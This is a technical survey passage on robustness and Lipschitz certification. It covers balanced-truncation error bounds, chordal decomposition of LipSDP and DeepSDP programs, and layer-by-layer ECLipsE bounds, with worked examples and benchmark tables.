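A proof about $G_r$ does not automatically apply to $G$, even when the two are very close. One example is a plant with two states, $B = (1,1)^\top$, $C = (1,1)$ and $A_{ij} = -1/(\sigma_i + \sigma_j)$, where $\sigma_1 = 0.495$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.01$. Substituting into the Lyapunov equations shows that this plant is already balanced. Dropping the second state leaves the filter $1/(s + 1/0.99)$, whose gain peaks at 0.99. The reduced loop is therefore stable with any uncertain part whose gain is at most 1.

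The full plant has a steady-state gain of $2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2) = 1.01$. If the uncertain part returns its input unchanged, signals in the full loop grow without limit. The error bound is 0.02, exactly the difference between the gains of the full and reduced plants, so including it in the analysis would have revealed the problem.

### The truncation error as an uncertainty

The repair is to write the plant as $G = G_r + E$ and treat $E$ as one more uncertain part. The analysis uses only the fact that $E$ is stable and that its gain is at most a proved number $\varepsilon$. With $e = Ew$, the loop becomes

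$$v = G_rw + e, \qquad \varepsilon^2|\hat w|^2 - |\hat e|^2 \ge 0 \ \text{ at every frequency.}$$

A certificate for this loop covers every plant within $\varepsilon$ of $G_r$, including the real one. A constant multiplier for $E$ adds one unknown to the program and no states.

Suppose a plant with 1,000 states reduces to 20. The Lyapunov matrix then has 210 unknowns instead of 500,500, and factorizing the linear system for one interior-point step takes about 3 million operations instead of $4\times10^{16}$. Suppose the reduced model has a gain of 0.90, the discarded singular values add up to 0.01, and the uncertain part has a gain of at most 1. The error bound is twice the sum of the discarded values, or 0.02, so the full plant's gain is at most 0.92 and the loop is stable.

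The S-procedure reaches the same conclusion with a multiplier $x$ for the error. At a frequency where the reduced gain is $g$, the plant's condition is

$$|G_r\hat w + \hat e|^2 - |\hat w|^2 + x\big(\varepsilon^2|\hat w|^2 - |\hat e|^2\big) < 0 \quad\text{for all } (\hat w,\hat e) \ne 0 ,$$

which for single signals means $x > 1$ and $(1 - g^2 - x\varepsilon^2)(x-1) > g^2$. With $x = 10$, the left side of the last inequality is 1.67 and the right side is 0.81. If the error bound is 0.12 instead, the left side never exceeds 0.54 and no multiplier works. The full plant's gain could then be anywhere from 0.78 to 1.02. It may well be 0.90, but the certificate has to allow for 1.02.

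An analyst can often avoid this loss by using the reduced model only to choose the multipliers. Once these are fixed, the eigenvalue test that checks a frequency condition between grid points also works on the full plant. For 1,000 states and constant multipliers, the test requires computing the eigenvalues of a matrix with 2,000 rows, which is routine. If the test passes, the proof applies to the original plant and needs no error bound. Treating the reduction error as uncertainty is more useful when the full plant is too large for the eigenvalue test, or when many analyses will use the same reduced model.

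### How tight the error bound is

The Hankel singular values also limit how accurate any reduction can be, because no model with $r$ states has an error below $\sigma_{r+1}$. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* therefore gives both an upper and a lower bound on the error. If $\sigma_{21}$ were 0.15 in the example, no 20-state model with a gain of 0.90 could pass the small-gain test.

*On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) notes that the upper bound is exact when the cut removes a single distinct value. For cuts that remove more than one, Opmeer and Reis (2014) prove a lower bound in *A lower bound for the balanced truncation error for MIMO systems*. It applies to a class of plants that includes those with symmetric $A$ and $C = B^\top$, and it equals twice the sum of the discarded values, divided by the number of inputs. With one input,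 the upper and lower bounds coincide. Heat conduction with a sensor at the heater is a typical case. All the discarded parts respond most strongly to constant inputs, so their errors add up.

Lightly damped structures are different because each vibration mode peaks at its own frequency. A mode with peak gain $p$ contributes two Hankel singular values of about $p/2$ each, so it adds about $2p$ to the bound. If 50 discarded modes have equal, well-separated peaks, the bound is close to $100p$, while the true error is about $p$.

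### Large sparse plants

Solving a Lyapunov equation with a standard dense method takes on the order of $n^3$ operations and $n^2$ memory. This is easy for 1,000 states, but with 100,000 states one Gramian occupies 80 gigabytes and computing it takes well over $10^{15}$ operations. If $A$ is sparse, low-rank methods can instead compute a tall, thin matrix $Z$ with $ZZ^\top \approx P$. A $Z$ with 100 columns occupies 80 megabytes, and most of the work is solving sparse linear systems.

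The usual error bound is then no longer rigorous. The common alternating-direction iteration approaches $P$ from below, so the computed singular values are too small. A factor with 100 columns gives at most 100 singular values, and the other 99,900 are missing from the sum. *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) derives correction terms for approximate Gramians. One of these terms is proportional to the square of the largest Hankel singular value, so a small relative error can outweigh the whole discarded tail. The analysis also bounds an average over frequencies (the $\mathcal H_2$ norm), whereas a small-gain test needs a bound at the worst frequency.

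Any proved bound on $G - G_r$ is enough, however, regardless of how one found $G_r$. Substituting the reduced model's state into the full equations gives

$$G - G_r = C(sI-A)^{-1}\rho(s), \qquad \rho(s) = B - TB_r + (AT - TA_r)(sI-A_r)^{-1}B_r .$$

The residual $\rho$ has only $r$ states, so computing its peak gain takes little computation. If $A + A^\top \preceq -2\alpha I$ for some $\alpha > 0$, then $(j\omega I - A)^{-1}$ has norm at most $1/\alpha$ and the error is at most $\|C\|\,\|\rho\|_\infty/\alpha$. We can check this condition with a sparse factorization. The bound remains rigorous with low-rank Gramians, but it can be very loose for a lightly damped plant, where $\alpha$ is very small.

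### Errors that matter and errors that do not

A single error bound treats all frequencies alike, but a feedback loop is more sensitive to model error at some frequencies than at others. Andersson repeats two examples by Skelton. In the first, the plant is $1/((s+1)(\epsilon s+1))$, and the model $1/(s+1)$ differs from it by less than $\epsilon$ at every frequency. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a controller gain of 10,000, the model predicts no oscillation, but the real loop has a damping ratio of only 0.05. In the second, the plant is $1/(s+1)$ and the model is $1/s$. The model's error is infinite at zero frequency, yet with a high controller gain the two closed loops behave almost identically.

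Frequency-weighted reduction is therefore designed to make $W_o(G-G_r)W_i$ small, with filters $W_o$ and $W_i$ that emphasize the critical frequencies. In the example with an error bound of 0.12, the loop would still pass if errors that large occurred only where the reduced gain was below 0.88. Enns's original weighted method has no error bound computable in advance, though Andersson lists later variants that have one. For a certificate, computing the weighted error after the reduction is enough. Including the weights in the analysis adds their states to the program, as dynamic multipliers do.

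Balanced stochastic truncation bounds the error relative to the model's gain. A relative error of 10 percent would limit the full gain in the example to 0.99.

Unstable plants need another change, because their Gramians are not finite. One option is to separate the unstable part, keep it whole and reduce the rest. Andersson warns that the separation can be numerically ill-conditioned. The other is to write the plant as a ratio of two stable systems, called coprime factors, such as

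$$\frac{1}{s-1} = \frac{1}{s+1}\left(\frac{s-1}{s+1}\right)^{-1} ,$$

and to reduce the factors. The certificate must then include errors in both the numerator and the denominator. A bound on these errors does not by itself bound the difference between the original and reduced plants, so the analysis has to treat them inside the stabilized loop.

### Reducing the uncertain parts as well

An uncertain parameter that appears in many places enters the analysis as many copies of itself, which also makes the program larger. Beck, Doyle and Glover (1996), in *Model reduction of multidimensional and uncertain systems*, extended balanced truncation to remove both states and copies. In discrete time, a delay plays the same role as an uncertain parameter, so one constant matrix with blocks $A, B, C, D$ can describe the whole system. The Gramians become solutions of LMIs,

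$$APA^\top - P + BB^\top \prec 0, \qquad A^\top QA - Q + C^\top C \prec 0 ,$$

in which $P$ and $Q$ have one diagonal block for the states and one for each parameter. Balancing each block separately keeps states and parameters apart, and the error is again at most twice the sum of the discarded values. In an example by Andersson with one delay and two copies of a parameter, one copy is redundant. The method assigns it a value of 0.0004 and so guarantees an error below 0.0008. The true error is zero, but the strict inequalities do not allow a value of zero.

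Getting this guarantee requires solving for a matrix $P$ whose state block has as many unknowns as the Lyapunov matrix that the reduction was supposed to avoid. Suitable block-diagonal Gramians may also not exist, as *SiMpLIfy* (2014) points out for systems made of connected parts. Here they exist only if some block-diagonal $P$ satisfies $APA^\top \prec P$, and finding such a $P$ already proves robust stability with constant multipliers. Structured reduction is therefore of little use for a first stability proof, but it suits a later gain analysis or controller design, preferably after ordinary truncation has removed most of the states.

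Andersson, Rantzer and Beck described the uncertain parts by IQCs, which also allows nonlinear components. Their method assigns each component a number, and simplifying any set of components causes an error of at most twice the sum of the numbers for that set. With 30 components, it takes 30 numbers instead of a comparison of about a billion possible simplified models. If the components are linear and time-invariant, the numbers can depend on frequency. Beck and Doyle's *Reducing uncertain systems and behaviors* gives complementary lower bounds on the error.

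For the Nordic power grid, Andersson and co-workers reduced the number of copies with a less computationally demanding method that drops small singular values. This method has no guaranteed error bound, so the resulting proof applies only to the simplified grid.

### Plants with a nonlinear part

Besselink, van de Wouw and Nijmeijer, in *Model reduction of nonlinear systems with bounded incremental L2 gain*, reduce only the linear part of a system. Let $\mu$ bound how strongly the nonlinear part amplifies differences between two signals, let $\gamma$ be the gain of the full linear part in the loop, and let $\varepsilon$ bound its reduction error. If $(\gamma + \varepsilon)\mu < 1$, the reduced system is stable. This result uses the gain of the full model to show that the reduced system is stable. Certification needs to use the reduced model to show that the full system is stable, and the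 same reasoning works if $\gamma$ is replaced by the gain of the reduced model.

They tested this on a flexible beam with a nonlinear damper, cutting the linear part from 80 states to 4. The table gives their bounds on the output error of the whole nonlinear system for three damper strengths.

| $\mu$ | Bound from the discarded singular values | Bound from the computed linear error |
|---|---|---|
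| 20 | 0.00903 | 0.0000053 |
| 40 | 0.01406 | 0.0000066 |
| 60 | none | 0.0000124 |

At $\mu = 60$, the singular-value bound is too weak to prove stability, but computing the actual error of the linear model proves stability and gives a tight bound. Besselink and colleagues attribute most of the conservatism to the bound on the linear part. That bound is also a single number for all input-output pairs, so a large error in one pair makes the test more conservative for the others.

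Other methods also reduce the nonlinear dynamics. *Controller Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Generalized Differential Balancing* (2021) treats a chain of 100 states coupled through sine functions. The error bounds indicate that a model with fewer than 5 states could be far off, and in simulation 5 states reproduce the chain well while 2 do not. Prajna and Sandberg, in *On Model Reduction of Polynomial Dynamical Systems*, also obtain an error bound before reducing the model. Their Gramians are polynomial functions found by sum-of-squares optimization, itself a form of semidefinite programming that requires rapidly more computation as the number of states grows.

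### Learned state-space models

Some neural networks for sequences use linear dynamical systems as layers, with ordinary activations between them. Balanced truncation applies directly to any such layer whose matrices are fixed after training. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025) penalizes the layers' Hankel singular values during training so that a few states account for most of their sum, then truncates the layers. The discarded values bound the error in each layer's map from input sequence to output sequence. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) truncates the layers during training instead. Later training steps change the layers, so the error bound from such a truncation does not bound the difference between the finished network and an uncompressed one.

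Bounds on the truncation error of single layers may not combine into a useful bound for a deep network. Suppose each of 12 layers maps zero to zero, amplifies differences by at most $g$, and has a truncation error of at most 1 percent of the size of its input. The output error is then at most $(g+0.01)^{12} - g^{12}$ times the size of the network's input. This factor is about 0.13 for $g = 1$ and about 253 for $g = 2$.

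An IQC analysis of the whole network could do better by treating the reduced layers as the plant, with the activations and truncation errors as uncertain parts. Cutting six layers from 256 states each to 16 would lower the number of Lyapunov unknowns from about 1.2 million to 4,656. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis for a trained state-space model.

Mamba-2, a widely used architecture of this kind, does not fit the classical theory because each layer computes its input and output matrices $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current data. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) uses the fact that the state transition is a scalar multiple of the identity matrix, so projecting the state onto a fixed subspace commutes with the recurrence. Keeping 32 of 128 state dimensions would cut state memory to a quarter. The smaller model reproduces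 exactly what the original computes within the retained subspace. The error from dropping the other dimensions depends on the data, and the discarded Hankel singular values do not bound it for every input, although they would for a fixed linear layer.

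## Splitting one large matrix constraint by chordal sparsity

Most entries of the LipSDP matrix are zero, and a solver can use those zeros to replace one large semidefinite constraint with several small ones. This keeps every neuron and gives the same bound, whereas model reduction shrinks a constraint by removing states that have little effect.

### Patterns as graphs

A graph can record which entries of a symmetric matrix may be nonzero. Each row is a vertex, and an edge joins vertices $i$ and $j$ if the $(i,j)$ entry may be nonzero. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, meaning an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle.

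Zheng and colleagues review the decomposition theorem for such patterns, which goes back to Griewank and Toint (1984) and Agler and co-authors (1988). If the pattern is chordal, a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite pieces, one for each maximal clique, with each piece zero outside the rows and columns of its clique. Their smallest example is tridiagonal:

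$$\begin{bmatrix}2&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&1&0\\1&0.5&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0.5&1\\0&1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The entry linking rows 1 and 3 is zero, so the graph is a chain with the cliques {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The pieces for these cliques overlap only in the middle entry, so splitting the matrix only requires dividing that entry between them. Each piece must receive at least 0.5 to be positive semidefinite, so a middle entry of 1 is just enough. If the middle entry were 0.9, no division would work, and the matrix would have a negative eigenvalue.

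Gaussian elimination finds the division in general. The first clique gets the smallest share that keeps its block positive semidefinite, here $1^2/2 = 0.5$, and the remainder is a positive semidefinite matrix with one fewer row and column. A chordal pattern always has an elimination order that never turns a zero into a nonzero, so one can repeat this step until no rows remain.

The theorem fails when the sparsity graph is not chordal. For example, suppose a 4×4 matrix has its rows connected in a ring, with 1.5 on the diagonal and the entries 1, 1, 1 and −1 between neighbours. Its smallest eigenvalue is $1.5-\sqrt2 \approx 0.09$, so it is positive definite. But a 2×2 piece with 1 or −1 off the diagonal is positive semidefinite only if its diagonal entries add up to at least 2. The four pieces therefore need a diagonal total of at least 8, and the matrix has only 6, so it cannot be split this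 way. A chordal extension fixes this by treating some zeros as if they could be nonzero. Here, adding one edge across the ring gives two cliques of three rows. Finding the smallest extension is NP-complete, but heuristics often find one close to the smallest.

### Adjacent layers as cliques

The LipSDP matrix is block-tridiagonal and couples only adjacent layers, so its graph, with one vertex per layer, is a chain. A chain has no cycles, so it is chordal, and its maximal cliques are the pairs of adjacent layers.

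Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, call the split program Chordal-LipSDP. They fold the output into the last hidden layer, so the matrix has one row for each input and hidden neuron. If layer $k$ has $n_k$ neurons, its clique with the next layer has $n_k+n_{k+1}$ rows. For any given multipliers and $\gamma$, the original matrix can be split into suitable pieces exactly when it passes the test. The split and original programs therefore have the same feasible multipliers and the same optimum.

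For a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, counting the input as a layer, chordal splitting replaces one constraint of size 10,000 with nine of size 2,000. If factorization time grows with the cube of the constraint size, the total falls about 14-fold, from $10^{12}$ to $9 \times 2{,}000^3 = 7.2\times10^{10}$.

### The price of the overlaps

That count leaves out the unknowns needed to divide the overlaps, which can make the computation much larger than it was before splitting when the layers are wide. Eight of the ten layers belong to two cliques, and for each of them the solver has to divide a symmetric 1,000 by 1,000 block between two pieces. This adds 500,500 unknowns per layer, or about 4 million in all, while the original program has only 9,001. A general-purpose interior-point solver needs about 650 megabytes for the original linear system, but 2 terabytes for the coefficients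 of a single overlap.

Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of the moment matrix, where the overlaps become consistency constraints requiring an entry to have the same value in every piece that contains it. They warn that these constraints can cancel the gain from smaller matrices. An interior-point method can avoid this by keeping the matrix whole and exploiting the zeros inside each step. It needs the logarithm of the matrix's determinant and its derivatives, all of which it can compute from a sparse factorization that creates no new nonzeros. This method adds no unknowns, but it loses the symmetry between primal and dual on which the standard solvers rely. First-order methods can also benefit, since their most expensive step is often an eigenvalue decomposition of each block, where the 14-fold saving applies directly.

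### Depth in the LipSDP experiments

Xue and colleagues tested Chordal-LipSDP on 50 networks with random weights, two inputs and two outputs. The networks had 5 to 50 layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the solver was MOSEK 9.3. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP on deep networks, especially beyond 20 layers. At 10 layers or fewer it was not always faster, which they attribute to the overhead of creating many small constraints and the large equation linking them. Chordal-LipSDP also needed more memory. The product bound took less than 0.1 seconds on every network.

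Their program has a tunable sparsity parameter $\tau$. At $\tau = 0$, every neuron has its own multiplier, as in LipSDP-Neuron. At higher values, extra multipliers couple neurons whose positions in the overall numbering differ by at most $\tau$, and each clique grows by $\tau$ rows. Pauli and colleagues showed that these coupling multipliers are invalid, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge in a note added after publication that in general only $\tau = 0$ certifies the Lipschitz constant. Raising $\tau$ lowered the computed number by at least a factor of ten, but this does not improve any proved bound.

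The valid pair constraint of Vahedi Noori and colleagues would fit this structure without enlarging the cliques if both neurons are in the same layer, because it involves only the neurons' outputs and inputs, and the inputs come from the layer before.

### A region of inputs and a condition on the output

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas designed a related program, DeepSDP, for verification. It combines quadratic constraints on the permitted inputs, the activations and the required output. Biases matter here, so the matrix has an extra row for the constant 1, which touches every layer. This row joins every clique, but the matrix can still be split. A condition that multiplies inputs by outputs is harder to handle because it connects the first layer to the last, which turns the chain of layers into a ring.

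Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, break the ring by adding the last hidden layer to every clique. The resulting program, Chordal-DeepSDP, is exactly equivalent to DeepSDP, but most blocks now contain an unneeded third layer. A second version, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, sets the unneeded entries to zero and splits again, which brings the largest typical block back to two layers and the constant. Xue and colleagues conjecture that this second split loses no accuracy, and they observed no loss. However, their timing experiments were unlikely to reveal any, because they bounded a single output coordinate. That bound involves no product of inputs and outputs, so the layers formed a chain and the decomposition theorem already covers blocks of two adjacent layers.

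The experiments used networks trained to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart in steps of 0.05 seconds. Composing $t$ copies of a network gives a deep network that predicts $t$ steps ahead. In one network, each step adds four hidden layers of 40 neurons. DeepSDP ran out of memory on this network at three steps, where the matrix has only about 484 rows, even though the machine had 692 gigabytes. On a narrower network with 10 neurons per layer, DeepSDP reached seven steps, and both split versions were much faster.

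Xue and colleagues also passed DeepSDP to the solver in its dual form, which often made it more than ten times faster. On the wider network, it was then more than three times as fast as Chordal-DeepSDP. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 was still the fastest on deep networks, in tests of up to 30 steps, or 120 hidden layers. Xue and colleagues found the speedup from dualization surprising and suspect that the dual form suits MOSEK's internal heuristics. The number of equations may be a simpler explanation. A matrix with 484 rows has about 117,000 distinct entries, and if the solver treats each as an equation, the linear system takes 110 gigabytes before any working copies. In the dual form, the size of the system depends on the number of multipliers, and there are only a few per neuron. Much of the speedup over the original DeepSDP may therefore come from avoiding a poor formulation.

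Extra constraints that involve only adjacent layers leave the sparsity pattern unchanged, so they can tighten the bound without enlarging the cliques. In a test of how strongly the cart-pole network amplifies its input, the slope constraints alone were too weak to prove any bound. Using precomputed ranges for the neurons gave bounds on the gain between 2.49 and 2.80 for one to five steps, and adding the other constraints lowered these bounds.

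### One moment matrix per pair of layers

The decomposition theorem has a dual, proved by Grone and co-authors in 1984. If only the entries inside the cliques of a chordal pattern are known, one can fill in the rest to make the whole matrix positive semidefinite exactly when every clique's block is positive semidefinite. A moment relaxation can therefore use a separate matrix for each pair of adjacent layers, as long as neighbouring matrices agree on the products within the layer they share. Requiring this agreement takes about half a million equations for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

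Dropping some of these equations enlarges the set over which the program maximizes, so the bound is weaker but still valid. Zheng and colleagues cite *Efficient neural network verification via layer-based semidefinite relaxations and linear cuts* (Batten et al., 2021) as using this idea. The cuts are additional linear inequalities that remove part of the enlarged set. Ueda and colleagues tested this method, called LayerSDP, and its smaller matrices did not prevent the solver failures on deep networks.

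*Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses the same cliques to strengthen the proof. It allows the multipliers to be polynomials in the neuron values rather than constants, and requires both the multipliers and the remaining expression to be sums of squares. The cliques still form a chain if each multiplier uses only variables from one pair of adjacent layers.

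With constant multipliers, this method is as accurate as DeepSDP. With second-order multipliers, its bounds were close to the true output range on a network with eight layers of eight neurons, but these multipliers require a larger matrix for each clique. Two layers of eight neurons have 16 variables, so a matrix indexed by the constant and the variables has 17 rows. Adding all products of two variables increases this to 153 rows, and two layers of 1,000 neurons would need about 2 million. Exploiting missing terms can reduce these sizes.

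Newton and Papachristodoulou timed the methods on networks with random weights, using MOSEK on a 4-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and stopping when a solution took more than 1,000 seconds. With constant multipliers, the split method scaled better than DeepSDP, both as they added layers and as they widened the layers of a 100-layer network. At 100 layers, their unsplit method exceeded the time limit beyond two neurons per layer. Second-order multipliers scaled worse than DeepSDP. The split method also gave tight bounds on a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons, but this was an easy case because the network's output was nearly constant.

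### Width, skip connections and attention

For $L$ layers of equal width, the saving from splitting is $L^3/(8(L-1))$ under the cubic count, whatever the width. Four networks with 10,000 rows each show how much depends on the shape:

| Layers × neurons | Blocks | Rows per block | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 99 | 200 | about 1,260-fold |
| 10 × 1,000 | 9 | 2,000 | 14-fold |
| 4 × 2,500 | 3 | 5,000 | 2.7-fold |
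| 2 × 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 | none |

Every clique is as large as two adjacent layers, so the method does not help with wide layers. Xue, Lindemann and Alur name this as a limitation. It did not affect their cart-pole networks, which get deeper with each simulated step but not wider.

Skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to a later layer, add edges to the graph. If every layer also feeds the layer two ahead, the cliques contain three layers, and the ten-layer network needs eight blocks of 3,000 rows. The saving drops from 14-fold to 4.6-fold. A single connection from the first layer to the last has the same effect, because it creates a ring, and adding edges to make the ring chordal produces eight cliques of three layers. If every layer feeds all later ones, the whole network is one clique.

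Attention, which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text, connects every position to every other. The positions therefore cannot be split into separate cliques, and for a text of 1,000 positions with 1,000 neurons each, one layer contributes a million rows.

### Smaller pieces at a loss of accuracy

Factor-width decompositions split even a matrix without zeros. They require the matrix to be a sum of positive semidefinite pieces, each nonzero only in $k$ chosen rows and the matching columns. Any such sum is positive semidefinite, so a certificate of this form is valid. But many positive semidefinite matrices are not such sums, so the solver may miss the best multipliers. A larger $k$ excludes fewer matrices but makes the pieces bigger. At $k = 2$ the program becomes a second-order cone program, which is simpler and has much more scalable solvers.

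The small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ shows how much accuracy this can cost. Its LipSDP matrix has three rows and no zeros, so chordal splitting does nothing, and the best bound is 2. Now require the matrix to be a sum of 2×2 pieces. Such a piece stays positive semidefinite if its off-diagonal entry changes sign. Changing the sign of the entry that links the two neurons turns the certificate into one for $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 3. No certificate of this form can therefore prove a bound below 3 for the original network. The value 3 is attainable:

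$$\begin{bmatrix}9&-3&-3\\-3&2&1\\-3&1&5\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}6&-3&0\\-3&1.5&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}3&0&-3\\0&0&0\\-3&0&3\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0.5&1\\0&1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The bound rises from 2 to 3, close to the product bound of 3.16, because pieces of this size cannot represent the cancellation between the two neurons. Applying the same idea inside a 2,000-row clique would give about 2 million 2×2 pieces.

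## Layer-by-layer Lipschitz certificates

Chordal splitting makes the matrices smaller, but the solver still has to find all the multipliers at once. Since the LipSDP matrix couples only adjacent layers, an algorithm can instead work through the network from input to output, fixing each layer's multipliers before moving to the next. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) presents two such algorithms. ECLipsE solves a small SDP for each layer, while ECLipsE-Fast replaces these SDPs with a formula.

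### Eliminating one layer at a time

Suppose a symmetric matrix has diagonal blocks $A$ and $C$ and off-diagonal blocks $B$ and $B^\top$, with $A$ positive definite. The matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its Schur complement, $C - B^\top A^{-1}B$, is. Gaussian elimination leaves this smaller matrix after it removes the rows of $A$.

In the LipSDP matrix, the top left block is the identity, so start with $M_0 = I$. Eliminating it changes only the next diagonal block. If the new block is positive definite, we can eliminate it too, and continuing through the hidden layers gives

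$$M_k = 2\Lambda_k - \Lambda_kW_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k .$$

After the last hidden layer, only the block $\gamma I - W_{l+1}M_l^{-1}W_{l+1}^\top$ remains. The smallest permitted $\gamma$ is therefore the largest eigenvalue of $W_{l+1}M_l^{-1}W_{l+1}^\top$, and its square root is the Lipschitz bound.

The later layers need nothing from the earlier ones except $M_k$. Kuang and colleagues explain what this matrix means. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in layer $k$'s outputs between two runs of the network, the slope constraints give

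$$\Delta_k^\top M_k\Delta_k \;\le\; \Delta_{k-1}^\top M_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1} \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; \|\Delta_0\|^2 .$$

If the input changes by at most 1 in length, $\Delta_k$ therefore stays inside the ellipsoid $\Delta^\top M_k\Delta \le 1$. The product bound passes on only the radius of a ball, while the ellipsoid also records the directions in which a layer responds weakly.

### Choosing the multipliers in turn

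At layer $k$, the matrix $M_{k-1}$ is already known. ECLipsE chooses $\Lambda_k$ to make the largest eigenvalue of $W_{k+1}M_k^{-1}W_{k+1}^\top$ as small as possible. The square root of this eigenvalue bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network up to the inputs of the next layer's activations. The same problem is to find the largest $c$ for which $M_k \succeq c\,W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$. This condition is quadratic in $\Lambda_k$, but using the Schur complement in reverse makes it linear:

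$$\begin{bmatrix} 2\Lambda_k - c\,W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1} & \Lambda_kW_k \\ W_k^\top\Lambda_k & M_{k-1}\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The unknowns are $c$ and one multiplier for each neuron in the layer.

Syed and Hu prove that any multipliers that make every $M_k$ positive definite satisfy the full LipSDP condition with the final $\gamma$, so the resulting bound is valid. The procedure can always find such multipliers at each layer, because the linear term $2\Lambda_k$ outweighs the quadratic one when the multipliers are small enough.

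The procedure's bound can be suboptimal because it chooses the multipliers for layer $k$ using the weights into layer $k+1$ but none after that. An extension of the small network from the first section shows how much this can loosen the bound. The first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. In the second layer, one neuron receives their difference and the other receives $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The network outputs only the first of these neurons.

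LipSDP still gives a proven bound of 2 for this network. ECLipsE sets the first layer's multipliers to limit the largest amplification into the second layer, which comes from the neuron that does not affect the output. Its final bound is 10.05. If we replace the weight 10 with a larger number $K$, ECLipsE's bound grows roughly in proportion to $K$, while LipSDP's stays at 2.

Xu and Sivaranjani call the loss minor, and their measurements support this for random networks. Wherever LipSDP finished, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1 percent higher. With a single hidden layer there is no loss, because the small SDP is then the same as the full one.

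### Formulas instead of SDPs

ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier $\lambda_k$ and ignores the next layer's weights. Let $\Gamma_k = W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top$, and let $s_k$ be its largest eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of $M_k$ is then $2\lambda_k - \lambda_k^2s_k$, which is largest at

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{s_k} .$$

With this choice, the smallest eigenvalue of $M_k$ is $1/s_k$, so $s_{k+1}$ is at most $s_k$ times the squared norm of $W_{k+1}$. Multiplying these inequalities over all layers shows that the ECLipsE-Fast bound is never looser than the product bound. It is tighter when the next layer amplifies directions in which the ellipsoid is narrow.

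Syed and Hu point out that making $M_k$'s smallest eigenvalue large does not necessarily minimize the final bound. They look for other formulas that keep $M_k$ positive definite, which is equivalent to $\Lambda_k^{-1} \succ \tfrac12\Gamma_k$. One therefore needs a diagonal matrix that exceeds a known matrix, and they give four ways to find one:

- **ECLipsE-SN** sets $\lambda_k = c/s_k$ for any $c$ between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast is the case $c = 1$.
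- **ECLipsE-GC** gives neuron $i$ the multiplier $c$ divided by the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of $\Gamma_k$. This is valid by the Gershgorin circle theorem, which bounds eigenvalues by row sums.
- **ECLipsE-GCS** rescales the neurons before taking the row sums.
- **ECLipsE-Shift** keeps the diagonal of $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ and covers the remaining entries with a multiple of the identity.

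On the original small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the product bound is 3.16 and ECLipsE-Fast gives 2.35. With its best $c$, about 1.52, ECLipsE-SN gives 2.08, the lowest bound possible with a shared multiplier. For ECLipsE-GC, the row sums are 6 and 3, so $c = 1.5$ gives the optimal multipliers, $1/4$ and $1/2$. The formula therefore gives the same bound of 2 as the SDP.

Syed and Hu compared the formulas on the MNIST networks that Xu and Sivaranjani had trained and on random networks. These are some of the bounds:

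| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | SN | GC | GCS | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, width 100 | 18.79 | 17.40 | 18.23 | 17.71 | 17.32 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, width 400 | 19.92 | 19.04 | 21.38 | 19.92 | 18.92 |
| Random, 100 layers, width 100 | 74.57 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.40 |

No formula is best everywhere, and the best $c$ also varies. For ECLipsE-SN, $c = 1.3$ improved the bounds on the MNIST networks but worsened them on the random ones. Every result is a valid bound, so one can try several formulas and values of $c$ and keep the lowest. ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS run faster than ECLipsE-Fast because they replace a singular value computation with sums.

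ECLipsE, which solves small SDPs, gave 57.73 on what appears to be the same 100-layer network. ECLipsE-GC therefore closes about two fifths of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE.

### Times and bounds by depth and width

For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate the computation at $O(n^4m^4)$ for LipSDP, $O(nm^4)$ for ECLipsE and $O(nm^3)$ for ECLipsE-Fast. They tested all three on random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output, using a 12-core laptop with 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute limit. The table shows times in seconds for 80 neurons per layer and, in the last two columns, the bound divided by the product bound.

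| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE bound | ECLipsE-Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 0.009 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 11.7 | 17.8 | 0.024 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 303 | 28.5 | 125 | 0.052 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 30 | over 900 | 43.3 | 393 | 0.056 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
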